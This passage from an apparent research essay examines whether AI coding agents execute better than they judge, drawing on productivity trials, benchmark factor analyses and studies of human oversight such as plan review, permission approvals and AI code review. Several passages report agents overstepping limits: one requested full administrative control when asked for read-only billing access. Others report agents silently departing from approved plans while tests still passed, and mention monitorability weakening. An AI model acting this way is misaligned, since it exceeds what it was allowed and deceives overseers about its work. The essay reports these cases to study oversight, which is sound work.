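People examined much less of the code, and the available measures of quality barely changed. Perhaps the agents' choices were good enough that the missing reviews would have changed little. Or reviewers may have been catching problems that these measures don't record, such as awkward designs, and the company will discover them later. He and colleagues cannot tell which, because they had no data on defects, incidents or how easy the code is to maintain.

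Agents' work also gets less review in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organizations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

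### From more code to more software

A pull request is only an intermediate product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub to measure how much of the extra code reached users. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who had been active a year earlier. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work unattended made 180% more commits, but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

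The table shows the separate effects of autocomplete (which suggests code as a person types) and interactive agents, as percentage increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The middle column comes from the formula explained below the table.

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, formula | Interactive agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228 | (starting point) | 741 |
| Files changed | 51 | 54 | 187 |
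| Commits | 36 | 30 | 109 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 19 | 65 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 13 | 26 |
| Releases | 10 | 9 | 20 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Let *X* be the output of the previous stage, *H* the human effort and *Y* the result, all relative to their levels before AI. In a standard form of this model, with the values that they fitted to the autocomplete data,

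*Y* = (0.75 *X*<sup>−3</sup> + 0.25 *H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>.

If human effort stays at 1 and the previous stage produces an unlimited amount, *Y* rises only to 0.25<sup>−1/3</sup>, or 1.59. Even infinitely many lines of code would therefore raise the next stage's output by at most 59%, because people would still have to do their part. For interactive agents, the measured rise in files changed is 187%, well above that limit. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that agents, unlike autocomplete, also do some of the work at later stages.

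The remaining human work includes reviewing changes, combining them and deciding when a version is ready. Some of this requires judgment, but the model shows only that this work limits output, not that agents would do it badly. A company that requires human approval for every release would have the same bottleneck even if its agents had excellent judgment. A release may also contain more changes than before, which a count of releases would miss.

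Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people used the additional software. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The share that received fewer than ten ratings in that time rose from about 79% to 86%. Developers may have built many apps that few people wanted, or users may need longer to find the new apps. Even if few people wanted them, the developers may have made the poor choices themselves, since the data do not show whether developers or agents came up with the apps.

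### METR's trial and the missing tasks

Counts of code and releases do not measure how much time agents save. METR tested this in early 2025 with a randomized trial. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). METR later noted that its maintainer study makes this result slightly less surprising, because code that passes tests may still need a lot of work.

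The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in February 2026. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for developers who had also taken part in the first trial and 4% less for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the real speed-up is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

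Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more selective. Because of these problems, METR calls the results only very weak evidence of how much the speed-up has grown, and it is changing the trial's design.

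People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. Respondents put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, when developers in the first trial were slower with AI, though the survey and the trial had different participants. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how much perceived and measured productivity had differed before.

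### What people still decide

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers how users and Claude divided decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

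The figures describe who made each decision, not who would have made it better, so they don't directly support the split claim. Anthropic also defines execution unusually broadly. Planning covers what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done, while execution covers which files to change, what code to write and even which programming language to use. The choice of language is a design decision, so Claude made more of the judgments than the 20% and 70% suggest. The analysis also leaves out sessions in which Claude worked without a person present, where it probably decided more for itself.

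By the strictest measure of success, which required firm evidence such as passing tests, 15% of sessions succeeded when users seemed to be novices at the task, compared with 28% to 33% when they had at least intermediate expertise. Claude also took about 12 actions per instruction from experts and about five per instruction from novices. Experts may supply judgment that Claude lacks, but clearer instructions may also explain much of the difference, because the model rated users' expertise partly by how precisely they gave directions.

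Anthropic's own staff delegate much more. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* appeared in June 2026, and by September Claude was writing more than 90% of the company's code, according to an October securities filing that Infobae reported. The Next Web article also describes an internal test of research decisions at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the researcher's judgment about what to do next 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

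The share of code Claude writes is weak evidence about its judgment, since a person could have made every important decision before Claude wrote a line. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) gives a more relevant figure. Anthropic's 26% estimate is for August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading work presumably requires making at least some decisions about it, so the company evidently trusts Claude with more than execution. But people still supervised the work, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models. Staff may also have given Claude the parts that were easiest to define.

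### How delegation can create the split

People tend to give agents the jobs they can specify and check. This can make agents seem better at execution than at judgment even if they are equally good at both.

Suppose a manager has 100 jobs that mostly need execution and 100 that mostly need judgment. In each group, the agent would complete 90% of the 50 jobs that suit it and 50% of the other 50, or 70% overall. The manager can easily tell which execution jobs suit the agent, because those have clear instructions and a test. She delegates those 50 and sees a success rate of 90%. She can't tell which judgment jobs suit it, so she delegates 50 at random and sees 70%. She concludes that the agent is 20 points worse at judgment, although the whole difference comes from how she chose the jobs.

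A user who believes an agent has weak judgment, and so keeps the judgment work for herself, will get no new evidence that could change her mind. The agent might improve for a year without her noticing. Anthropic's 70% and 20% figures could therefore come from users who have learned that Claude plans badly, who only believe it does, or who want to decide what gets built.

METR's second trial gives direct evidence that developers choose this way. They kept out of the trial the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Without those tasks, AI looks less useful in METR's results than it does in the developers' ordinary work, which still includes them. A developer's impression of agents and a trial's estimate can therefore differ even if both are accurate for the tasks they cover.

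The maintainer study avoids this problem because the developers who normally delegate work did not choose the faults the agents received. But SWE-bench Verified contains only faults with a clear enough description and a usable test, so its creators had already selected jobs that are easy to specify and check.

Careful delegation can also hide poor judgment in agents. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers decided which changes to request from an agent and could do the work themselves when they expected the agent to get it wrong. The share of changes that were later undone stayed steady, but if developers delegated well, this could have happened even with agents that had poor judgment. The share therefore reflects how well people and agents worked together and can't show what the agents would have chosen alone.

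## Comparisons across models and over time

When researchers give many models the same tests, how people delegate work can't distort the results, and the scores can show whether execution and judgment vary independently.

### Why a gap in scores does not prove two abilities

An agent may score much lower on tests of judgment than on tests of execution simply because the judgment tests are harder. Suppose that each model has a single ability *a*, each test has a difficulty *d*, and the model's chance of success is

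1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(*a* − *d*)</sup>).

The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty. If the execution tests have difficulty 1 and the judgment tests difficulty 4, a model of ability 2 scores 73% on execution and 12% on judgment. It looks good at execution and bad at judgment, although a single ability produces both scores. A model of ability 4 scores 95% on execution and 50% on judgment.

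The formula comes from item response theory, a family of methods used in educational testing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) takes a similar approach, placing the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI uses this approach for its Capabilities Index and fits a logistic curve to the scores on each benchmark.

Two separate abilities would produce a different pattern:

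| | Execution test (difficulty 1) | Judgment test (difficulty 4) |
|---|---|---|
| **If there is one ability** | | |
| Model A, ability 2 | 73% | 12% |
| Model B, ability 4 | 95% | 50% |
| **If there are two abilities** | | |
| Model C, execution 4, judgment 2 | 95% | 12% |
| Model D, execution 2, judgment 4 | 73% | 50% |

If a single ability determined both execution and judgment, the model with more of it would score higher on every test, however hard or easy. Evidence for two separate abilities would therefore be one model beating another at execution but losing to it at judgment, by margins too large to be chance.

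Execution and judgment could be separate abilities even if models that are better at one are always better at the other. If developers work on both at the same time, each new model will beat the last at both, even if progress on one does nothing for the other.

### What factor analysis has found

Factor analysis looks for such patterns across many tests, starting from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If models that do well in one column also do well in the others, a single number for each model predicts most of the table. The analyst then checks whether a second number improves the predictions by more than it would with random data. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to these correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has.

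Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports such an analysis, using principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. This first component captured about half the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, across benchmarks as different as graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and software repair.

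Rank correlations also point to a strong general factor. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Two studies of older models disagree about the number of factors. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) found one, while *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. None of the three corresponds to judgment, meaning choosing a plan or knowing when to stop.

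Epoch AI's second component was only borderline significant. Models with high scores on it were good at agentic tasks, such as office work and operating a computer, but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The top five were all Claude models and the bottom five were all from OpenAI, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". It does not separate execution from judgment, since an agent doing office work needs both.

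Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, performance on every task depends on one underlying ability, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic worked hard on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

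Factor analysis of these data can't show whether judgment is a separate ability, because the data include almost no tests of it. Nearly all the benchmarks that Epoch AI lists have a correct answer or an end state that a program can check. A few require planning, such as one in which the model builds factories in the game Factorio, but none involves choosing between research proposals or designs.

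The method may also make models look more alike than they are. Few models have scores on every test, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models. The correlations come partly from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI notes that METR's data, for instance, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and those two would rank in the same order on almost any test.

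To distinguish between these possibilities, Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on a benchmark of something unusual, which models have not seen in training, correlate with general capability. TASTE, which tests how well models choose between safety proposals, seems suited to this check, but nearly all of its 19 models scored within the range expected from guessing, so their ranking is mostly noise.

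### Where rankings agree and where they reverse

CodeTaste offers a small check because it tested the same five agents on refactoring both with detailed instructions and with only a focus area. GPT-5.2 came first, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini second and Qwen3 last under both conditions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax M2.7 swapped third and fourth place. The rank correlation is 0.9, and two random orderings of five agents would agree at least this closely only about 4% of the time.

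The scoring produces some of this agreement, however. An agent gets credit only if its code passes the tests, so careful execution helps under both conditions. If we ignore the tests and count only how many of the developer's changes each agent reproduced, the correlation falls to 0.2. By that count, Sonnet 4.5 ranks third with instructions and first without them, while GPT-5.2 ranks first with them and third without. Two separate abilities would produce a reversal like this, but so could chance, because Sonnet 4.5 leads by only 12.0% to 10.6% without instructions and each figure has a margin of error of more than four points.

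Thillen and colleagues report that model rankings on CodeTaste correlate with those on other coding benchmarks, and they infer that models already learn some human refactoring preferences from ordinary training. They give the example of GPT-5.2 ranking above Qwen3, but these models differ so much in strength that almost any test would rank them in that order.

The experiment by Cheng and colleagues on impossible tasks shows a clearer reversal. Qwen3.5-9B completed more of the original tasks than GPT-5.5 did but wrongly continued on three times as many of the impossible ones, though GPT-5.5's greater caution may explain part of this. In SlopCodeBench, code structure also got worse from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7 but improved across successive OpenAI models.

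These results suggest that models don't always get better at knowing when to stop or at designing code as their general capability improves. They aren't evidence that the two skills belong to a single ability called judgment, since a model could be good at declining impossible tasks and bad at structuring code.

### Does open-ended work keep pace?

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects that clients paid for, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

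Many of the early failures Mazeika and colleagues found were basic, including corrupt or empty files, missing parts, amateurish work, and inconsistencies between files. Much of this is poor execution, although handing in an incomplete project also shows poor judgment about when to stop. Because these agents failed almost every project, their faults may differ from the ones that still cause Fable 5.2 to fail nearly six in ten.

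The rise is important because no program scores these projects. The client's brief sets the goal, but the agent has to choose a design and decide when it is good enough. Agents can evidently improve very quickly at work that only a person can judge, at least when someone else has set the goal.

METR's estimate of the pace of improvement at Anthropic covers a different kind of work, well-specified tasks. After 11 weeks of research with access to internal data, METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on these tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, was growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its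 Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The size of the acceleration depends on the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and 1.4 when the data include other developers' models. The conclusion also depends on whether unreleased models are considered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise steady pace. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

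Even a precise estimate would provide little evidence about judgment, because an index of this kind summarizes general capability mostly from tasks with clear answers. The factor analyses have the same limitation.

METR has begun to fill that gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks that depend heavily on judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

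Models still improved at designing evaluations. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar is presumably lower than real usefulness, since no design was really useful. Two grades a year apart also can't show whether judgment is improving faster or slower than coding, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

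An earlier METR evaluation found strong execution and weak judgment in the same model. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. On a separate, open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. But the same contrast could appear if both tasks drew on a single ability and the research task were harder.

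OpenAI's internal data cover ordinary assignments from its own staff. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. In the logistic model, these are gains of about 1.0 and 1.3 units of ability, so agents improved at least as much on the longer tasks, which probably contain more decisions.

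Real assignments remain much harder for agents than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the longest tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. The lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. Naam adds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. Weak judgment is only one possible cause of the gap, because real tasks are also vaguer and depend more on knowledge of the company. The same factors could explain METR's weak evidence that merge rates are rising more slowly than test scores.

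### The line between checkable and uncheckable work

Perhaps the important division is between work that a program can check and work that it can't. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between the two. They point out that most evaluations of AI's ability to automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify. They cite the rejected papers from the shadow evaluations as a sign that open-ended research is different.

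Two rejected papers can show that a gap exists, but not that it is growing. A growing gap would also be compatible with a single ability behind both execution and judgment. In the worked example, a model of ability 0 scores 27% on the easier tests and 2% on the harder ones, a gap of 25 points. The gap is 61 points at ability 2 and 45 at ability 4. If open-ended tasks differ only in being harder, the gap should widen for a while and then close.

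A checker makes good work easier to reward in training, and it lets an agent try many approaches and keep the one that succeeds. Both effects would make agents better at checkable work, even when that work requires difficult choices.

Some evidence doesn't fit this division either. The Remote Labor Index has no automatic checker, yet scores on it rose about sixteenfold in 13 months. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes writing this code as core software engineering. Programs can test much of the code for speed and correctness, while someone monitoring a training run has to decide whether an odd result matters. The tasks may differ in difficulty for other reasons, but neither checkability nor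 a simple split between execution and judgment predicts that agents would do better at monitoring.

### Mathematical proofs and wide search

Mathematics involves very difficult choices, but a program can verify every step of a formal proof. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours.

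If all the agents worked throughout, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work. With so many attempts, each agent needs only a small chance of choosing well. Suppose that one agent in a thousand picks an approach that leads to a proof, and that they choose independently. The chance that at least one of the 10,000 succeeds is

1 − 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>,

which is more than 99.99%. The checker then identifies the successful attempt. Without a checker, someone who picked one of the 10,000 answers at random would be right 0.1% of the time. The same judgment leads to almost certain success in one case and almost certain failure in the other.

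But wide search alone can't explain the result. There are so many possible arguments that even 10,000 agents choosing blindly would never find a proof. A checker confirms that a step is valid but not that it helps reach a proof, so the agents needed some sense of which directions were promising. We could learn more about their judgment from how many of them found the successful approach, and how early, than from the proof itself.

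It is also unclear who chose the approach. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important part of the judgment and the agents carried out the approach. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that infinite speeds can arise with no outside force. Terence Tao described the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026).

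In all these cases, people had also decided long before that the problem was worth solving. The proofs are strong evidence that agents can find a way to reach a fixed, checkable goal, but much weaker evidence that they can choose the goal.

### Can judgment be trained?

If judgment lags because developers have had few ways to reward it, training on good choices should improve it. SWE-Manager supports this, since training on maintainers' decisions made an open model with 8 billion parameters better than GPT-5 at choosing between proposed fixes. The result also reverses the expected ranking, because nobody would expect a model that small to write better code than GPT-5. So at least one kind of judgment can improve without a matching gain in general ability.

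In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks, using outcomes rather than opinions as training data. After training on about 6,000 pairs from published papers, a system based on GPT-4.1 was right 77% of the time on newer pairs, while frontier models without this training did no better than chance. On ideas about language processing, the system was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for human experts. The test covers only ideas that someone had already thought worth trying and publishing, so it leaves out much of what research taste involves.

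Showing a model a few examples of good judgment is less reliable. When Baig and colleagues added researchers' earlier preferences to the instructions for TASTE, some models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, improved, but others, such as Opus 5, did not. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A model trained on such data might learn to predict a few people's preferences without getting better at recognizing good research.

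The kinds of judgment that improve first may be those whose data takes the least expert time to collect. In the TASTE study, each group of five questions took four researchers two and a half hours each, or about 90 hours for all 45 questions. That produced 92 usable pairs, at about an hour of expert time per pair. Wen and colleagues could take thousands of pairs from results that other researchers had already published, and a test suite can score a patch without an expert.

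## What follows for human oversight

If agents execute well but judge poorly, a person should set the goal and approve a plan, then leave the agent to carry it out. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor already offer a "plan mode", in which the agent reads the code, writes a plan and waits for approval before it edits anything. The supervisor then spends time reviewing the plan instead of the finished code. Whether this is better depends on whether the faults are in the plan or the code, how many of them each kind of review catches, and how long each takes.

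### Plan review and result review

Suppose an agent has 100 tasks, each with at most one fault, either a bad plan or a bad execution of a good plan. Reviewing a plan takes 10 minutes and catches 80% of bad plans. Reviewing a finished result takes 30 minutes and catches 60% of all faults. Reviewing every plan therefore takes 16.7 hours, and reviewing every result takes 50 hours. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

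| Faults in 100 tasks | Caught by plan review | Per hour | Caught by result review | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 bad plans, 10 bad executions | 24 | 1.44 | 24 | 0.48 |
| 10 bad plans, 30 bad executions | 8 | 0.48 | 24 | 0.48 |

When most faults are bad plans, an hour of plan review catches three times as many faults as an hour of result review. When the numbers are reversed and most are execution errors, both kinds of review catch the same number per hour, but plan review alone misses 32 of the 40 faults, while result review alone misses 16.

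A supervisor could also review both plans and results. In the first case, plan review would leave 6 bad plans and 10 bad executions, assuming the agent carries out every corrected plan properly. Result review would then catch 9.6 of those 16 on average, or one for every 5.2 hours of work. That is probably worth the time for code that handles payments, but not for a prototype.

The advantage of plan review also depends on how well the reviewer spots bad plans. In the first case, a reviewer who catches only 27% of them finds 8 in 16.7 hours, which is no better per hour than reviewing results.

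### Plans that the approver cannot assess

In Monospace Mentor's *AI can be a great help in doing the wrong thing well* (2026), the developer Jochen Lillich describes approving a plan without understanding it. Lillich's coding agent had connected a side project to the streaming service Twitch, then proposed a follow-up to make the connection more resilient. The proposal included "a safe cleanup tombstone" and "independent EventSub operation fencing". Lillich knew nothing about these mechanisms but trusted that the agent did.

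The first attempt took hours, and a separate agent that reviewed it found too many flaws to save it. Lillich then told the coding agent to try again in smaller pieces. This time the code came with tests and seemed to cover every situation, including one in which Twitch issued an access token and the application failed to store it. But the code was far more complicated than a simple website needed. Lillich asked for a critical review of whether it was useful enough to justify the extra maintenance. The answer was no, and the whole episode had taken a day.

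Splitting work into smaller pieces is common advice, and here it seems to have improved the execution of a plan that nobody should have approved. The question that exposed the problem didn't require any knowledge of Twitch, so Lillich could have asked it before any coding began.

Other developers approve plans in the same way. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the change later or expected to inspect the code. That can be sensible, but one of the five had skipped a section that would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft. Some trusted agents in unfamiliar areas because they lacked the knowledge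 to check the work, which makes plan review weakest where developers most need it.

A clearer plan may help reviewers, though perhaps less than it seems to. Felder and colleagues built a tool called Waypoint that marks a plan's assumptions and decisions and lets a reviewer comment on each one. Sixteen developers planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Their average willingness to let the agent go ahead was 3.9 out of 5 with Waypoint and 3.4 without it. Their scores on a quiz about the code and the plan did not differ significantly, but with three questions and 16 people, the quiz could easily have missed a real improvement. A well-organized plan may also make people more confident without helping them understand it.

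Reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 without it, including the time the agent spent on revisions. At 18 minutes per plan, plan review in the first case above would still catch 0.8 faults an hour if it still caught 80% of bad plans.

The supervisor's knowledge also matters during the work. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions still ended in success backed by firm evidence, compared with 4% of novices'. Novices gave up without any new code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for other users.

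### After the plan is approved

An agent may not follow the plan that a person approved. The open models that Oota and colleagues tested often skipped steps they had declared. Felder and colleagues had agents implement all 32 plans from their study without supervision, then checked whether the agents followed the requirements, design constraints and tests that developers had added during review. The agents followed 31 of 33 of these additions with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with ordinary plan mode. Six of the seven they missed in ordinary plan mode concerned tests, final checks or delivery in stages, which help a person verify the work.

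This comparison is rough because the developers asked for different things under the two conditions. Waypoint's agents also took 45% longer to write the code and cost 26% more.

One developer had approved a shared component for fetching bookmarks, to avoid changing 83 places in the code separately. The agent created the component, used it in one place and patched the others individually, across 34 files. The result passed every test for the feature, as did the other 31 implementations and 16 more that agents wrote without any plan. The tests could not show whether an agent had followed the approved design.

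Dhanorkar and colleagues found that several developers relied largely on their review of the agent's plan to judge the finished work, because they assumed the agent had followed the plan.

An agent that follows its plan still has to make choices the plan leaves open. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a request for read-only access to billing data, which Claude tried to provide with a role that gives full administrative control of the company's cloud account. Someone who had approved "set up read-only billing access" would have approved a good plan, because the dangerous decision came later, in what looked like a routine step.

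Felder and colleagues suggest that the agent should need new approval whenever the plan's scope, assumptions or evidence change. That would cover only changes the agent notices. It would have helped with the billing role only if the agent had recognized that full control went beyond the request, so the permissions also need a limit or a separate check.

### How people approve, interrupt and review

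Users of Claude Code seem to examine plans much more closely than individual actions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but approve 97% of its requests for permission to take an action, according to Anthropic. Many of those actions are routine, so most approvals are probably correct. To test whether people also approve dangerous actions, Anthropic had an outside company run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary request.

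The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while an automated check called auto mode caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They stopped only six commands that auto mode allowed, so a tester and auto mode together would have caught 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone.

The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Still, the gap is so large that approving every step looks like a poor use of a supervisor's time, but Anthropic recommends that people review actions affecting important live systems.

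Experienced users of agents have already moved away from approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude act without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong, and argues against rules requiring approval of every action. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

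The reasons for stopping show how people and agents divide decisions. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), while Claude most often stopped on its own to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Claude also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Agents can therefore hand some decisions back to people, although Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

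Outside Anthropic's data, most corrections come after the agent has finished a turn. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers of public projects who had agreed to share them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and in another 45.7% they responded to its work with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. Only 59% of the agents' code ended up in the saved project.

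The share of these sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the saved code also rose, from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. An automated scanner found 3.8 times as many new security flaws per line in code from such sessions as in code that people wrote themselves. Yet users kept 65% of what the agent wrote in such sessions, compared with 56% when they shared the coding. They may have kept more because the code suited them better or because they examined it less.

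The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched an agent while it worked, partly because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) did not always watch either, but those who saw a fundamental problem stopped the agent and went back to planning. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred to check in at key milestones. The most common worry, shared by 13 of the 21, was subtle bugs that pass review.

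Much of the work agents finish gets no recorded review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular open-source projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, another 23% were reviewed only by agents, and only about 16% had a recorded review involving a person. Some maintainers probably read the code without leaving a comment.

Automated oversight may also become less reliable. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had expected in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026).

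### Getting agents to act on faults

The research agents in the shadow evaluations identified serious faults in their papers when asked, but rarely acted on them. If that pattern is common, people supervising agents should not rely on an agent to decide when its own work needs review or what to do about the findings. Supervisors can schedule reviews by a separate agent at set points, including one before coding begins. A person can then decide which findings are fatal, which need repair and which to ignore.

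Lillich's experience supports separate reviews, because a separate agent condemned the first attempt and a requested review condemned the second. Such reviews are also cheap. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), a review by Claude Opus 5.5 cost about nine cents on average. But the experiment also shows that AI reviewers miss a lot.

Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's original tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels identified 55 of them as wrong. The models could read the code and run their own tests. The table shows the share of wrong patches they accepted.

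| Reviewer | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all models and effort settings, the reviewers rejected 41% of the wrong patches they saw and 9% of the correct ones. Wrong patches are less common in practice than in this sample. Shen and colleagues found that about one in six Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests fails the stricter ones. If 167 of 1,000 such patches were wrong, the reviewers would reject about 69 of them, along with 71 of the 833 correct ones. About half of their rejections would therefore be mistaken, and about 11% of the patches they accepted would still be wrong.

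The reviewers may be better than this suggests, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not have required the behavior that the stricter test checked. A reviewer could reasonably have accepted those patches. Without them, the results no longer show that more effort helps. Most rejections of wrong patches named the actual defect, which gives a person something specific to investigate. An AI review is therefore more useful as a list of possible faults than as a final decision.

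Someone also has to follow up on the list. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that 85% to 87% of reviews started by AI agents ended after the first comment. Some developers may have fixed the fault without replying, but others may have ignored it. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. None of these studies tested whether having a person rank an AI reviewer's findings improves outcomes. The case for doing so comes mainly from the research agents, whose reviewers listed fatal flaws among minor ones without making them stand out.

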